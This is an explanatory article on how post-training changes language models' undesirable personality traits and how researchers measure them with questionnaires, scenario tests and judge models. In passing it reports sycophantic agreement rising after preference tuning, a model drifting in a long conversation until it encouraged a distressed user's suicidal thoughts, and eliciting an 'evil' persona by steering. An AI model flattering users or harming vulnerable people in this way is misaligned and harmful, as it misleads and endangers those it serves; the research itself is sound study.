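# Whether post-training suppresses undesirable personality traits in language models, and how the suppression is measured

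## What would it mean for post-training to suppress a personality trait?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training. The resulting assistants tend to be patient, agreeable, modest and slow to anger, and their answers to personality questionnaires fit that description. One explanation is that post-training suppresses less attractive traits, such as cruelty, vanity and manipulativeness, which the model picked up from the text it first learned to predict. But "suppress" can mean several things, and a model that has lost a trait differs in practice from one that has the trait but doesn't show it.

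### From base model to chat model

Training starts with pretraining. The model receives the beginning of a document, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or a piece of one) that comes next. The model learns a distribution P(w_{n+1} | w_1 … w_n), where each w is a token. To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

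The Allen Institute for AI has published every stage of this process for its Olmo 3 models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report that the larger version took about 47 days of pretraining and about 9 days of post-training. Pretraining consisted of a main stage on about 5.5 trillion tokens and two shorter stages. In one of the shorter stages, the developers mixed in instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for later training. So a modern base model has already seen some assistant-like text, and comparing it with its chat version may understate how much such text changes a model.

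Post-training of Olmo 3 begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce the responses, using the same next-token objective as in pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study that reuses the Olmo 3 recipe, lists 2.1 million examples for this stage and 150 thousand pairs of responses for the next.

Preference tuning uses those pairs, each a chosen and a rejected response to the same prompt, to make the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a separate reward model to people's rankings and then trains the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Olmo 3 uses, skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains. The preferences need not come from people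 or concern character. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the Olmo developers built one large block of pairs by taking the chosen response from a big model and the rejected one from a much smaller model. This method does not use kindness as a criterion, so if the tuned model comes out kinder, that is a by-product of other differences between the two models' answers.

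The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts problems that a program can check, such as mathematics, and is rewarded only for correct answers. Other post-training methods target character more directly. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) mentions constitutional training, in which developers train a model to follow a written specification of how it should behave.

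With a system prompt, by contrast, a developer tells the model who it is or how to act by placing text before the conversation, without any training. Chat models learn to obey such text during post-training, but base models don't, which complicates any comparison between the two. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) had to replace instructions to be evil with a third-person sketch of a character named Alex and ask what Alex would do.

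### Why a base model can speak as anyone

Predicting text involves personality because text has speakers. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, includes a story that the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed. In the story, Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the job himself and gives her a lukewarm reference that spoils her chances. To continue such stories well, a model needs some working representation of ambition and betrayal, just as it needs one of arithmetic to complete a sum.

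*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how to turn a pretrained language model into a conversation partner without further training. A hidden preamble, written like the opening of a script, describes a helpful assistant and includes some sample dialogue. The most plausible continuation is then whatever that character would say. If the preamble describes a bully instead, the most plausible continuation is what a bully would say. The conversation itself can also change the character, because each new turn adds to the description of the speaker and may override what the preamble said.

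The base model has no authentic voice, they argue, so the bully is not its real self. It can produce disagreeable characters because its training text is full of them, and it can produce pleasant ones for the same reason. Its trait score is an average over whichever characters the prompt makes likely. "Suppress" is therefore slightly misleading, since it suggests that post-training pushed down a single nasty personality.

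Such a speaker is usually called a persona. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the set of characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone may write formally at work and casually to friends and still have one persona.

The formal statement of *the persona selection model* treats post-training as an update of this spread. Pretraining leaves a distribution over personas, and with it several hypotheses about the assistant character, which may be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training example, a response y to an input x, then counts as evidence about who is speaking:

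P(persona | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, persona) × P(persona)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model starts with probabilities of 0.6 for a helpful assistant, 0.3 for a sarcastic one and 0.1 for a malicious one. The helpful assistant would give a certain polite reply with probability 0.9, the sarcastic one with probability 0.3 and the malicious one with probability 0.1. Training on one example of that reply changes the probabilities of the three assistants to about 0.84, 0.14 and 0.016, which makes the malicious one about six times less likely than before. Further examples would lower its probability more, but never to zero, and a prompt that is strong evidence for the malicious assistant could raise it again.

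Marks and colleagues offer this as a way of viewing training, and they are unsure how completely it explains assistants' behavior. Training does not literally apply Bayes' rule. This view also does not guarantee that a network keeps a usable representation of a persona that training has made very improbable, so researchers need to test whether unwanted personas survive.

### Which traits, and undesirable for whom

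*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari et al., 2023) defines personality as characteristic patterns of thought, feeling and behaviour, and calls the model's version "synthetic" to distinguish it from the human one. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim et al., 2024) takes a narrower definition from psychology, in which personality is an enduring pattern of behaviour and language rather than an inner mechanism. The narrower definition is enough here, because calling a model disagreeable describes a regularity in its output without claiming that it experiences anything.

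The research mostly uses two sets of traits, the Big Five and the Dark Triad. The Big Five grew out of a list of about 18,000 terms for describing people, which the psychologists Allport and Odbert compiled in 1936. Over the next half-century, others reduced the list to five dimensions by factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of ratings that rise and fall together. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) summarise this history in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* and note that studies across languages also support a six-factor alternative, HEXACO. The Dark Triad is a set of three socially aversive traits. The facets in the table below come from Lee and colleagues, and the last column follows ordinary expectations of an assistant.

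| Trait | Some of its facets | Pole that usually counts as undesirable |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | fantasy, aesthetics, ideas | neither clearly |
| Conscientiousness | order, dutifulness, self-discipline | low |
| Extraversion | warmth, assertiveness, excitement seeking | neither clearly |
| Agreeableness | trust, altruism, compliance, modesty | low |
| Neuroticism | anxiety, angry hostility, depression | high |
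| Machiavellianism | cynical worldview, strategic manipulativeness | high |
| Narcissism | grandiosity, entitlement, superiority | high |
| Psychopathy | impulsivity, thrill-seeking, low empathy | high |

Agreeableness can be undesirable in an assistant, because compliance is one of its facets and an assistant can be too compliant. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that the rate of sycophantic agreement, meaning agreement with the user whether or not the user is right, more than doubles in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 after preference tuning. Post-training can therefore increase an unwanted trait as well as reduce one.

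Whether a trait is undesirable also depends on the model's role. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) asked a psychologist to judge 17 traits that a model might show when it answers patients. The psychologist marked ten as undesirable, including premature reassurance and excessive validation, which might pass for kindness in ordinary chat, and judged another, an exploratory stance, desirable only in moderation.

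Some users want models that can display undesirable traits. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested how well models predict the recorded responses of 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Chat models did worse than their base models, though the average gap was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation for models with instruction training. The test covers human behaviour in general, not dark traits in particular. But one use they have in mind is simulating patients to train psychiatrists, and a trainee would learn little from a patient who is always calm and cooperative.

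### Four different requests

Someone studying manipulativeness in a model can ask it what manipulative people are like, ask whether it is manipulative itself (a self-report), or tell it to be manipulative. They can also give it an unrelated task, such as writing a letter to a landlord about a late repair, and check whether the letter is manipulative. Post-training might change the model's response to any one of these requests without changing its responses to the others.

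Geng and colleagues found that a chat model can represent a trait without readily adopting it. They measured how 385 trait scales relate to one another in the internal activity of a small model, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, and compared these relations with those in volunteers' ratings of fictional characters. The two sets of relations correlated at 0.77, so the model represents quite well which undesirable traits go together. Yet instructing it with a negative trait word alone often failed to bring out the trait. The researchers got more usable responses when they added a character, such as Petyr Baelish, the schemer in *Game of Thrones*.

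So the request to adopt a trait has two forms: a trait instruction, which names only the trait, and character role-play, which supplies someone to be. (Whether a model that obeys either one has thereby failed to suppress the trait is a separate dispute.)

A model's self-reports can also differ from its behavior. Serapio-García and colleagues warn that a model that describes itself as agreeable on a questionnaire may not behave agreeably in other tasks. Lee and colleagues use extraversion as an example, distinguishing between asking a model whether it is outgoing and sociable and asking it to recommend a hobby to see whether it picks a sociable one.

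### A notation and three readings

Some notation, which is this reference's own bookkeeping and not a standard of the field, keeps the comparisons straight. Let T(m, p) be the trait score of model m under prompt p, from 0 to 1, and let p0 be a neutral prompt, one that neither names a trait nor assigns a character. Then:

Default suppression = T(base, p0) − T(chat, p0)

Elicited rise = T(chat, p) − T(chat, p0)

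In a hypothetical example, a base model scores 0.45 on a test of Machiavellianism and the chat model scores 0.08, rising to 0.80 when a prompt tells it to be manipulative. Default suppression is 0.45 − 0.08 = 0.37, and the elicited rise is 0.80 − 0.08 = 0.72. Most of the trait has disappeared from the chat model's ordinary answers, but a single instruction raises its score well above the base model's.

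For agreeableness and conscientiousness, T has to measure the low pole, because that is the unwanted one. A negative default suppression means that post-training raised the trait, as with sycophancy in Olmo 3. Default suppression and the rise under prompting are not independent evidence, because both are calculated from the chat model's default score. If that score should be 0.18 instead of 0.08 because the scorer counted refusals as zeros, suppression falls to 0.27 and the rise falls to 0.62. T(base, p), the base model's score under an equivalent prompt, is easy to forget but also matters. If it is 0.95, post-training has lowered the prompted score as well as the default.

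p0 is the harder problem because the same words are not equally neutral for both models. A chat model answers them as the assistant, but a base model has to infer who is speaking and may treat a questionnaire item as part of a psychology paper or a forum thread. Default suppression therefore reflects both a change in character and the replacement of many possible characters with a fixed one.

Even if the 0.08 is measured perfectly, it is consistent with three possibilities. The disposition may be gone, so that only teaching the model the trait again would bring it back. The disposition may still be present but not shown by default, in which case the right context would bring it out. Or only the self-description may have changed, so that the chat model describes itself as not manipulative but writes a letter to the landlord that is as manipulative as the base model's would be.

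Testing the third reading requires comparing a model's self-reports with its behavior in tasks, using neutral prompts for both. The rise seen when the trait is elicited does not help test this reading.

It does bear on the choice between the first two readings, though less decisively than the score of 0.72 suggests. A defender of the first reading can reply that a novelist who writes a convincing poisoner has no disposition to poison anyone, and that a model which writes manipulative lines on request shows only that it knows what manipulation sounds like. The reply has some force, but if Shanahan and colleagues are right, it applies equally to the base model's 0.45, which was also role-play. The two readings must then be told apart by how easily the trait can be brought out, and a trait that needs an explicit order is harder to bring out than one that appears unasked. Lu and colleagues describe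 a case in which nobody asked for the harmful behavior. In a long conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted from its usual manner until it encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

A small elicited rise is ambiguous in the other direction, since a model may refuse an instruction that it could carry out. Zeng and colleagues ran into this with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, when they tried to find its persona vector for "evil". A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait. To find it, they needed examples of the model behaving that way, but the model refused to produce any. They then took the vector from a fine-tuned variant of it and added that vector to the original model's activity, and the trait appeared.

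## How are personality traits measured in a language model?

Default suppression and the elicited rise are both differences between trait scores, so their accuracy depends on the test that produces T. Researchers use four kinds of test: questionnaires written for people, yes/no statements written by another model, multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, and free writing graded by a second model. When Lee and colleagues compared the Big Five Inventory, a set of yes/no statements and their own scenario test, the scores for the same trait in the same model often did not match.

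### Questionnaires written for people

Studies in this area repeatedly use three human questionnaires. The Short Dark Triad has 27 items, the Big Five Inventory has 44, and the long form of the IPIP-NEO, which also covers the Big Five, has 300. Each item is a short statement, such as "You are talkative" or "You like to get revenge on authorities", and the respondent rates their agreement with it or its accuracy on a five-point scale.

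Some items describe the opposite of the trait, so the scorer reverses the answers to them before averaging. On a scale from 1 to 5, an answer of x to a reversed item counts as 6 − x. Suppose a model gives a 4 to "I worry about things" and a 2 to "I keep my cool". Both items measure neuroticism, but the second is reversed, so its 2 counts as a 4. The average is 4, and rescaling to a 0–1 range gives T = (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75.

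Many questionnaire items assume the respondent has a body or a social life, so it is unclear what a model's answer would mean. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) checked five Big Five inventories for content validity, here meaning whether the items are appropriate for describing a language model. The original items, written for humans, fell short, but items adapted for models could reach an acceptable level.

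### Yes/no statements written by a model

Human questionnaires are also short, so in 2022 Perez and colleagues had a language model write a longer test. It has 8,000 personality items, and Lee and colleagues call it Anthropic-Eval. A typical item presents a statement, such as one in favour of unorthodox ideas, and asks whether the model would say it, yes or no. The trait score is the share of answers that match the trait.

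With so many items, one odd answer hardly affects the score. But the model is still describing itself, and it may do so inaccurately or decline to answer.

### Scenario questions: the TRAIT test

Lee and colleagues built their scenario test, TRAIT, to avoid asking models about themselves. They started with the 71 items of the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad. GPT-4 expanded these into 1,600 more specific descriptions, because a word like "talkative" can mean speaking at length or starting conversations. For each description, the researchers drew 20 situations at random from ATOMIC10×, a database of 6.45 million entries of everyday common sense. GPT-4 picked the five most relevant and turned each into a short scenario ending in a question, for 8,000 scenarios in total. Each has four possible answers, two that suit someone high in the trait and two that suit someone low in it.

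For example, the extraversion item "I'm outgoing and sociable" was first turned into a description of someone who prefers sociable hobbies to quiet ones. In the scenario, a person walks to clear their mind but finds that inviting friends makes the walk social instead of peaceful. The four options for what to do next are to start walking alone, keep up the social walks, find a new quiet hobby, or invite a new friend to a mindfulness class. The social walks and the class are the high-extraversion answers.

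Two graduate students with a background in psychology judged a sample of 200 items and identified the high and low answers correctly 97.5% of the time. The labels are therefore clear, but a model may also find the answers easy to tell apart, and could then pick whichever looks better. In the walking example, a model that recommends solitary walks to someone who wants peace may also just be giving sensible advice. TRAIT tests what a model recommends, which is closer to an assistant's ordinary work than a self-description is, but it doesn't directly test how the model acts.

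TRAIT's prompt ends with the word "Answer:", and the researchers look at the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D as the next token, so the model doesn't have to write anything. Models often favour a particular letter, so the researchers ask each question twice with the answers in different positions. The answers that indicate a high level of the trait are A and C the first time, and B and D the second. They then average the two probabilities for each answer and treat the answer with the highest average as the model's choice. The numbers below are invented.

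| Answer | First order | Second order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| High 1 | A: 0.50 | B: 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Low 1 | B: 0.30 | A: 0.60 | 0.45 |
| High 2 | C: 0.15 | D: 0.08 | 0.115 |
| Low 2 | D: 0.05 | C: 0.12 | 0.085 |

This model is biased toward the letter A. It would have chosen a high answer in the first order alone, but it chooses Low 1 over both orders, so the item counts as low. The trait score is the share of items that count as high.

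The same calculation works for a base model. A base model may not obey an instruction to choose an answer, but a letter is a natural continuation after a question and four lettered answers, and the researcher only needs to compare the probabilities of the four letters. Lee and colleagues can therefore score base and chat models on the same scale, and they find lower Dark Triad scores in the chat models.

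However, the scoring rule discards the answer probabilities. The item in the table counts as fully low even though the two high answers have a combined probability of 0.465. A model could therefore score 0 on psychopathy while giving substantial probability to psychopathic answers on every item. Reporting these probabilities would help readers tell an absent trait from one that is merely not shown.

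### Free responses and a judge model

In the fourth method, the researcher asks open questions, such as how to deal with a colleague who takes credit for other people's work, and the model replies in its own words. A second model, the judge, uses a description of the trait to score each reply from 0 (no sign of the trait) to 100. T is the average score divided by 100.

Of the four methods, free responses are the closest to how people use chat models, and they can reveal a manner, such as contempt or flattery, that multiple-choice answers would miss. But the judge may make errors, such as rating bluntness as cruelty or missing manipulation because it is polite. A judge scoring cruelty will also probably give a refusal a score near 0, which treats declining to answer as evidence of kindness. Base models are hard to test this way because they may continue the question instead of answering it.

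### Refusals are missing data

Language models often refuse to answer questionnaires written for humans. When Lee and colleagues had eight models answer in free generation, the models refused an average of 45.7% of the Short Dark Triad items, compared with 3.3% of TRAIT's Dark Triad items. Refusal rates on the Short Dark Triad varied widely by model and prompt template. GPT-3.5 refused none of the items, while Tulu2-7B, an open chat model, refused all 27 under one template and fewer than a fifth under another.

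Some refusals are unrelated to the trait being measured. When asked whether it was talkative, Mistral-7B-instruct replied that it had no personal preferences or emotions, a reply it might have given to any item. Other refusals depend on the item's content. When asked whether it would endorse deception as a means to its goals, Llama3-8B-instruct answered, "I cannot provide a statement that promotes dishonesty and manipulation." If a model refuses mostly the items it would otherwise have endorsed, the score from its remaining answers will be too low.

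Take a hypothetical test of Machiavellianism with 20 yes/no items. If it had to answer everything, a chat model would say yes to 8, a score of 0.40. Instead it refuses 10 items, including 7 of those 8, and says yes to one of the 10 that it does answer. The researcher can now calculate several scores:

| Treatment of the 10 refusals | Trait score |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 1/10 = 0.10 |
| Count them as "no" | 1/20 = 0.05 |
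| Count each as half a "yes" | 6/20 = 0.30 |
| Count them as "yes" | 11/20 = 0.55 |

Suppose the base model answers every item and also scores 0.40. Leaving out the refusals gives a default suppression of 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30, although the two models would have given the same number of yes answers. The second and fourth rows are the lowest and highest scores possible given the data. A careful study would report that range, or at least the refusal rate.

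It makes sense to count refusals separately instead of folding them into T, because a model that won't discuss manipulativeness may still write a manipulative letter. A refusal to endorse manipulation may nonetheless be some evidence of suppression, and *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) treats non-answers as a signal in their own right.

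TRAIT removes refusals differently, by comparing only the probabilities the model assigns to the four answer letters. This gives the researcher an answer to every question, but some are answers the chat model would never have written.

### What makes one test better than another

Psychologists judge a test by its validity (whether it measures what it is supposed to) and its reliability (whether it gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed). Lee and colleagues defined both terms for language models.

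The TRAIT paper assesses content validity by how evenly a test covers the facets of a trait. It uses GPT-4 to label each item with a facet, then calculates three measures of diversity. One is evenness, the entropy of the facet shares divided by its maximum: J = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln S, where pᵢ is the share of items on facet i and S is the number of facets. For Machiavellianism, which the paper divides into three facets, J would be 1 if each facet had a third of the items, and about 0.58 if one had 80% and the others 10% each. Averaged over the three measures, TRAIT scored higher than Anthropic-Eval, with 71.9 against 61.1 for the Big Five. This is narrower than the content validity that Zierahn and colleagues tested, since a test can cover every facet evenly with items that make no sense for a machine.

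They use "internal validity" to mean that a model's scores respond to instructions. For example, they tell a model that it is an assistant with high or low extraversion and check whether its extraversion score moves in the right direction. They measure internal validity as the share of cases in which the score does so.

They measure reliability by sensitivity, the percentage of items on which the answer changes when it shouldn't. They tried three prompt templates, reversed the order of the options and paraphrased the questions. The table gives percentages averaged over the eight models. Lower is better except for internal validity.

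| Test | Refusals in free generation | Internal validity | Template sensitivity | Order sensitivity | Paraphrase sensitivity | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five Inventory | 53.9 | 45.0 | 37.2 | 62.0 | 22.9 | 40.7 |
| IPIP-NEO | 49.5 | 40.0 | 44.5 | 62.3 | 24.5 | 43.8 |
| Anthropic-Eval, Big Five | 41.7 | 62.5 | 27.2 | 36.7 | 27.1 | 30.3 |
| TRAIT, Big Five | 3.1 | 77.5 | 31.6 | 33.5 | 24.5 | 29.8 |
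| Short Dark Triad | 45.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 | 66.5 | 27.3 | 49.5 |
| Anthropic-Eval, Dark Triad | 40.6 | 41.6 | 33.9 | 40.2 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| TRAIT, Dark Triad | 3.3 | 83.3 | 28.1 | 28.2 | 16.8 | 24.4 |

TRAIT is the steadiest of the three for dark traits, which matter most here, with an average sensitivity of 24.4 against 49.5 for the Short Dark Triad. For the Big Five, it is barely steadier than the yes/no statements (29.8 against 30.3), and almost all of its advantage comes from fewer refusals and higher internal validity.

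The order column shows the most worrying results for the human questionnaires. When the researchers reversed the options of the Short Dark Triad, Tulu2-7B changed its answer on all 27 items, whichever template they used. A model that selects options by position, regardless of their wording, would be expected to produce this result.

Some TRAIT scores also vary widely between templates. OLMo-7B-instruct scored 22.2 and 21.3 out of 100 for psychopathy under two of the templates and 74.0 under the third, so a test with only one template could have produced a low or a high score. Apart from GPT-3.5, the eight models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and all are now old, so the exact percentages may not carry over to current systems.

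Internal validity needs particular care here because it is nearly the same measure as the elicited rise. If post-training has made a model unable or unwilling to act out psychopathy, its score won't rise when the prompt calls for a psychopathic assistant, and the test will look invalid by this standard.

### How far scores move

Lee and colleagues count changed answers without measuring how large the changes are. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues measured the size of the changes in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (AAAI 2026), using a framework called PERSIST. They gave the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad to 25 open models with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters. The models answered the questions one at a time, usually with their earlier answers still in the conversation. Each model answered the questionnaires with the questions in 250 random orders, and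 the researchers also prepared 100 paraphrases of every question. In the main experiments they set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, to zero, so the variation came from changes in the text.

The researchers calculated the standard deviation of a model's answers to the same question across runs. It fell as models got larger, but stayed above 0.3 points on the five-point scale even in models with more than 400 billion parameters. Paraphrasing added to the variation from reordering, but only in the four models with more than 50 billion parameters.

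Question order mattered only when earlier answers stayed in the conversation. This fits the view of Shanahan and colleagues that each turn adds to the description of the speaker, so a model that happens to begin with a cynical answer is more likely to keep giving cynical answers. Keeping the earlier answers made the smaller models much less consistent and the four largest more consistent.

Two attempts to make models' answers more stable failed. Tosato and colleagues rewrote the questionnaire items that don't fit a machine, changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", but the answers were about as unstable as before. Letting models reason before answering increased the variation in most cases, apparently because a model's justifications differed between runs and led to different answers.

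A standard deviation of 0.3 for a single question is equivalent to 0.075 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each Dark Triad trait has nine questions, and averaging them would reduce this to 0.025 if their errors were independent. They probably aren't, because an early answer can influence later ones, so the error in a trait score is likely to be between 0.025 and 0.075. An error of that size would matter little for a default suppression of 0.37, as in the earlier hypothetical example, but it could account for one of 0.05. The largest models may also look more stable than they are, because their dark-trait scores are lower and answers near the bottom of the scale have little room to vary.

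### Agreeing with an item and its opposite

A test can give the same result every time without measuring the intended trait. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) found that models often agreed with statements describing them as introverted and also with statements describing them as extraverted. Psychologists call this acquiescence. It is a form of response bias, which is a preference for one end of the scale regardless of the item's content.

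Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separated this bias from the trait with a simple model of a single answer:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here x is the answer, m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's level of the trait, b is the response bias and ε is noise. The sign k is +1 for an item that describes the trait and −1 for an item that describes its opposite. The trait pushes answers to the two sorts of item in opposite directions, but the bias pushes them in the same direction. Let F be the average answer to the direct items and R the average answer to the reversed items, before turning them round. Then the two quantities can be estimated separately:

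θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

Consider a model that answers 4 to everything on a five-point scale. F and R are both 4, so the estimated trait is exactly 3, the midpoint, and the bias is 1. On a test with no reversed items, the same model would get a 4 and appear to be high in the trait. (Such models exist. Five of the 56 chat models in the study gave the same number for every item of the IPIP-NEO.)

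Meyer and colleagues compared the 56 models with 20,993 people. Among people, the correlation between F and R ranged from −0.82 to −0.69 across the five traits, as expected if people differ mainly in personality. Among models it was positive, ranging from 0.61 to 0.81. Under the formula above, the share of variation between respondents that comes from bias is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is this correlation, which gives 81–90% for models and 9–16% for people. Larger open models were only slightly less biased than small ones. The ten proprietary models were less biased, but still more biased than the average person.

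Consistent answers across a test's items are the usual evidence that the test is reliable, but this evidence is weaker for language models. Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of this consistency, reached 0.85 to 0.96 for the models on tests with few or no reversed items (items where agreeing indicates less of the trait). Scores that high would normally suggest a coherent trait. On balanced tests, which have similar numbers of regular and reversed items, the agreement between items fell to around zero.

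These results concern differences among chat models, so they would not reveal a shift that post-training had produced equally in all of them. Meyer and colleagues did not test base models, so it remains unknown whether post-training also changes response bias. If it does, it would seriously distort measurements of suppression. A base model that leans towards "agree" and a chat model that leans towards "disagree" would score very differently on a test of direct dark-trait items, even with the same underlying trait score. TRAIT gives some protection by swapping the positions of the high and low answers, so that a preference for one letter favours both equally.

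### Are there five traits to measure?

Zierahn and colleagues gave the most suitable of their five inventories to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only about 3% of the variance in scores. By contrast, *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* found that model identity explains substantial variation and that profiles partly reproduce on repeated testing, though less well across languages. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) also found coherent and fairly stable profiles, but left open whether they are psychologically valid.

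The studies may disagree less than they appear to, because they used different tests and divided up the variation differently. Meyer and colleagues also found that a model's response bias is stable, so a reproducible profile may partly reflect that bias. A 3% share doesn't rule out a consistent effect of training, since Zierahn and colleagues themselves found that post-training shifted scores towards socially desirable traits.

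Factor analysis of people's answers yields five separate traits, but the 2023 analysis had already failed to recover them in models. In the larger sample, four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92. So a report that a chat model is more agreeable, more conscientious and less neurotic than its base model may describe a single change three times.

The Dark Triad may have the same problem. Lee and colleagues found correlations of 0.90 to 0.97 among its three traits in GPT-3.5, compared with 0.25 to 0.50 in studies of people. They suspect that the correlations were so high partly because their prompts told the model what personality to have.

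## Do chat models score lower on undesirable traits than their base models?

An early study suggested that post-training could raise a model's scores on some undesirable traits. In *Evaluating Psychological Safety of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) gave the Short Dark Triad and the Big Five Inventory, both scored from 1 to 5, to the base model GPT-3 and three later, post-trained OpenAI models. All three scored higher than GPT-3 on Machiavellianism and narcissism, but they also scored lower on psychopathy and neuroticism and higher on agreeableness.

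| Respondent | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.13 | 3.02 | 2.93 | 3.30 | 2.93 |
| InstructGPT | 3.54 | 3.49 | 2.51 | 3.87 | 2.84 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.26 | 3.34 | 2.13 | 4.03 | 2.91 |
| GPT-4 | 3.19 | 3.37 | 1.85 | 4.44 | 2.32 |
| Average person | 2.96 | 2.97 | 2.09 | 3.78 | 2.90 |

On a scale from 0 to 1, default suppression from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is 0.27 for psychopathy, −0.09 for narcissism and −0.015 for Machiavellianism. The Machiavellianism figure is too small to mean much, but InstructGPT's rise in that trait, about 0.10 on the same scale, is harder to dismiss.

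Li and colleagues argue that the Big Five Inventory misses Machiavellianism and narcissism because its statements use positive language. They think a chat model can learn to behave politely and still be manipulative and vain. But the wording of the Short Dark Triad or the quality of GPT-3's answers could explain the scores more simply.

### Prudent advice and random answers

Several of the Machiavellianism items are cautious advice, such as "It's not wise to tell your secrets." Another, "Most people can be manipulated", is closer to a factual claim than a confession. The psychopathy items are much cruder ("Payback needs to be quick and nasty"). A model that had learned to give sensible answers would agree with the advice and reject the threats, which is roughly the pattern in the table. Narcissism falls somewhere between the two. A model scores higher on it by denying that compliments embarrass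 it, which might well be an honest answer for a program.

Acquiescence, the habit of agreeing that *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* found in models, could add to the effect. In the formula that Meyer and colleagues use for a single answer, a response bias b raises the score on a direct item by b and lowers the score on a reversed item by b. If a share r of a test's items are reversed, the average is

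score = θ + (1 − 2r)b

where θ is the true level of the trait. Machiavellianism has no reversed items, so its score includes the whole of b. Narcissism has three reversed items out of nine and picks up b/3, while psychopathy has two and picks up 5b/9. Suppose a stronger habit of agreeing caused InstructGPT's entire rise of 0.41 points in Machiavellianism. The same habit would have raised narcissism by 0.14 and psychopathy by 0.23. In fact, narcissism rose by 0.47 and psychopathy fell by 0.42. So a habit of agreeing could account for the Machiavellianism result but not for most of the rise in narcissism, and it would have hidden part of the fall in psychopathy.

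GPT-3's score of 3.13 for Machiavellianism may not reflect any level of manipulativeness. Its eight trait scores on the two tests all lie between 2.93 and 3.30, close to the midpoint of 3. Li and colleagues presented every statement with the five options in all 120 possible orders and sampled three answers for each order. This cancels any preference for a particular position, so a model that always picked the first option would average exactly 3. The rise to 3.54 may therefore show a model starting to respond to the questions.

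On a life-satisfaction questionnaire scored from 5 to 35, GPT-3 scored 9.97 and GPT-4 scored 27.02. Random answers would average about 20, the midpoint, so GPT-3 didn't answer everything at random.

GPT-3 and the later models may also differ in more than their post-training. Li and colleagues describe InstructGPT as a fine-tuned GPT-3 and infer that the whole series shares the same pretraining data, but they acknowledge that they know little about that data. If GPT-4's pretraining was different, its scores reflect that difference as well as its post-training.

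Llama 2 Chat 7B's scores depended greatly on the test. Its Machiavellianism score on the Short Dark Triad was 3.31, or 0.58 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1, while Lee and colleagues measured 0.30 on the TRAIT scenarios. For narcissism, the two scores were 0.59 and 0.19. These gaps are larger than any change in those two traits between GPT-3 and its successors.

### Llama 2 after each training stage

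Lee and colleagues used TRAIT, which gives scores from 0 to 100, to test Meta's Llama 2 7B base model and two successive post-trained versions of it. Tulu 2 SFT is Llama 2 7B after supervised fine-tuning on a collection of examples, Tulu2Mix. Tulu 2 DPO is Tulu 2 SFT after preference tuning on the UltraFeedback dataset.

| Trait | Llama 2 7B | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning |
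|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 51.8 | 74.7 | 75.3 |
| Conscientiousness | 75.6 | 86.0 | 85.2 |
| Extraversion | 56.3 | 33.4 | 35.0 |
| Neuroticism | 34.6 | 18.1 | 20.8 |
| Openness | 68.1 | 59.9 | 59.8 |
| Psychopathy | 56.6 | 6.8 | 5.4 |
| Machiavellianism | 47.8 | 12.4 | 13.0 |
| Narcissism | 46.3 | 8.6 | 8.8 |

Supervised fine-tuning raised agreeableness by 22.9 points and lowered the three dark traits by an average of 41 points, the 81.1% drop the paper reports. Preference tuning then changed no trait's score by more than 2.7 points.

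The 81.1% figure comes from one of the three prompt templates. The same calculation gives a drop of about 78% under the second template and 56% under the third, where psychopathy fell only from 51.2 to 27.2. The average drop over all three is about 72%, which is still large, but the results vary too much between templates to treat 81.1% as a precise estimate.

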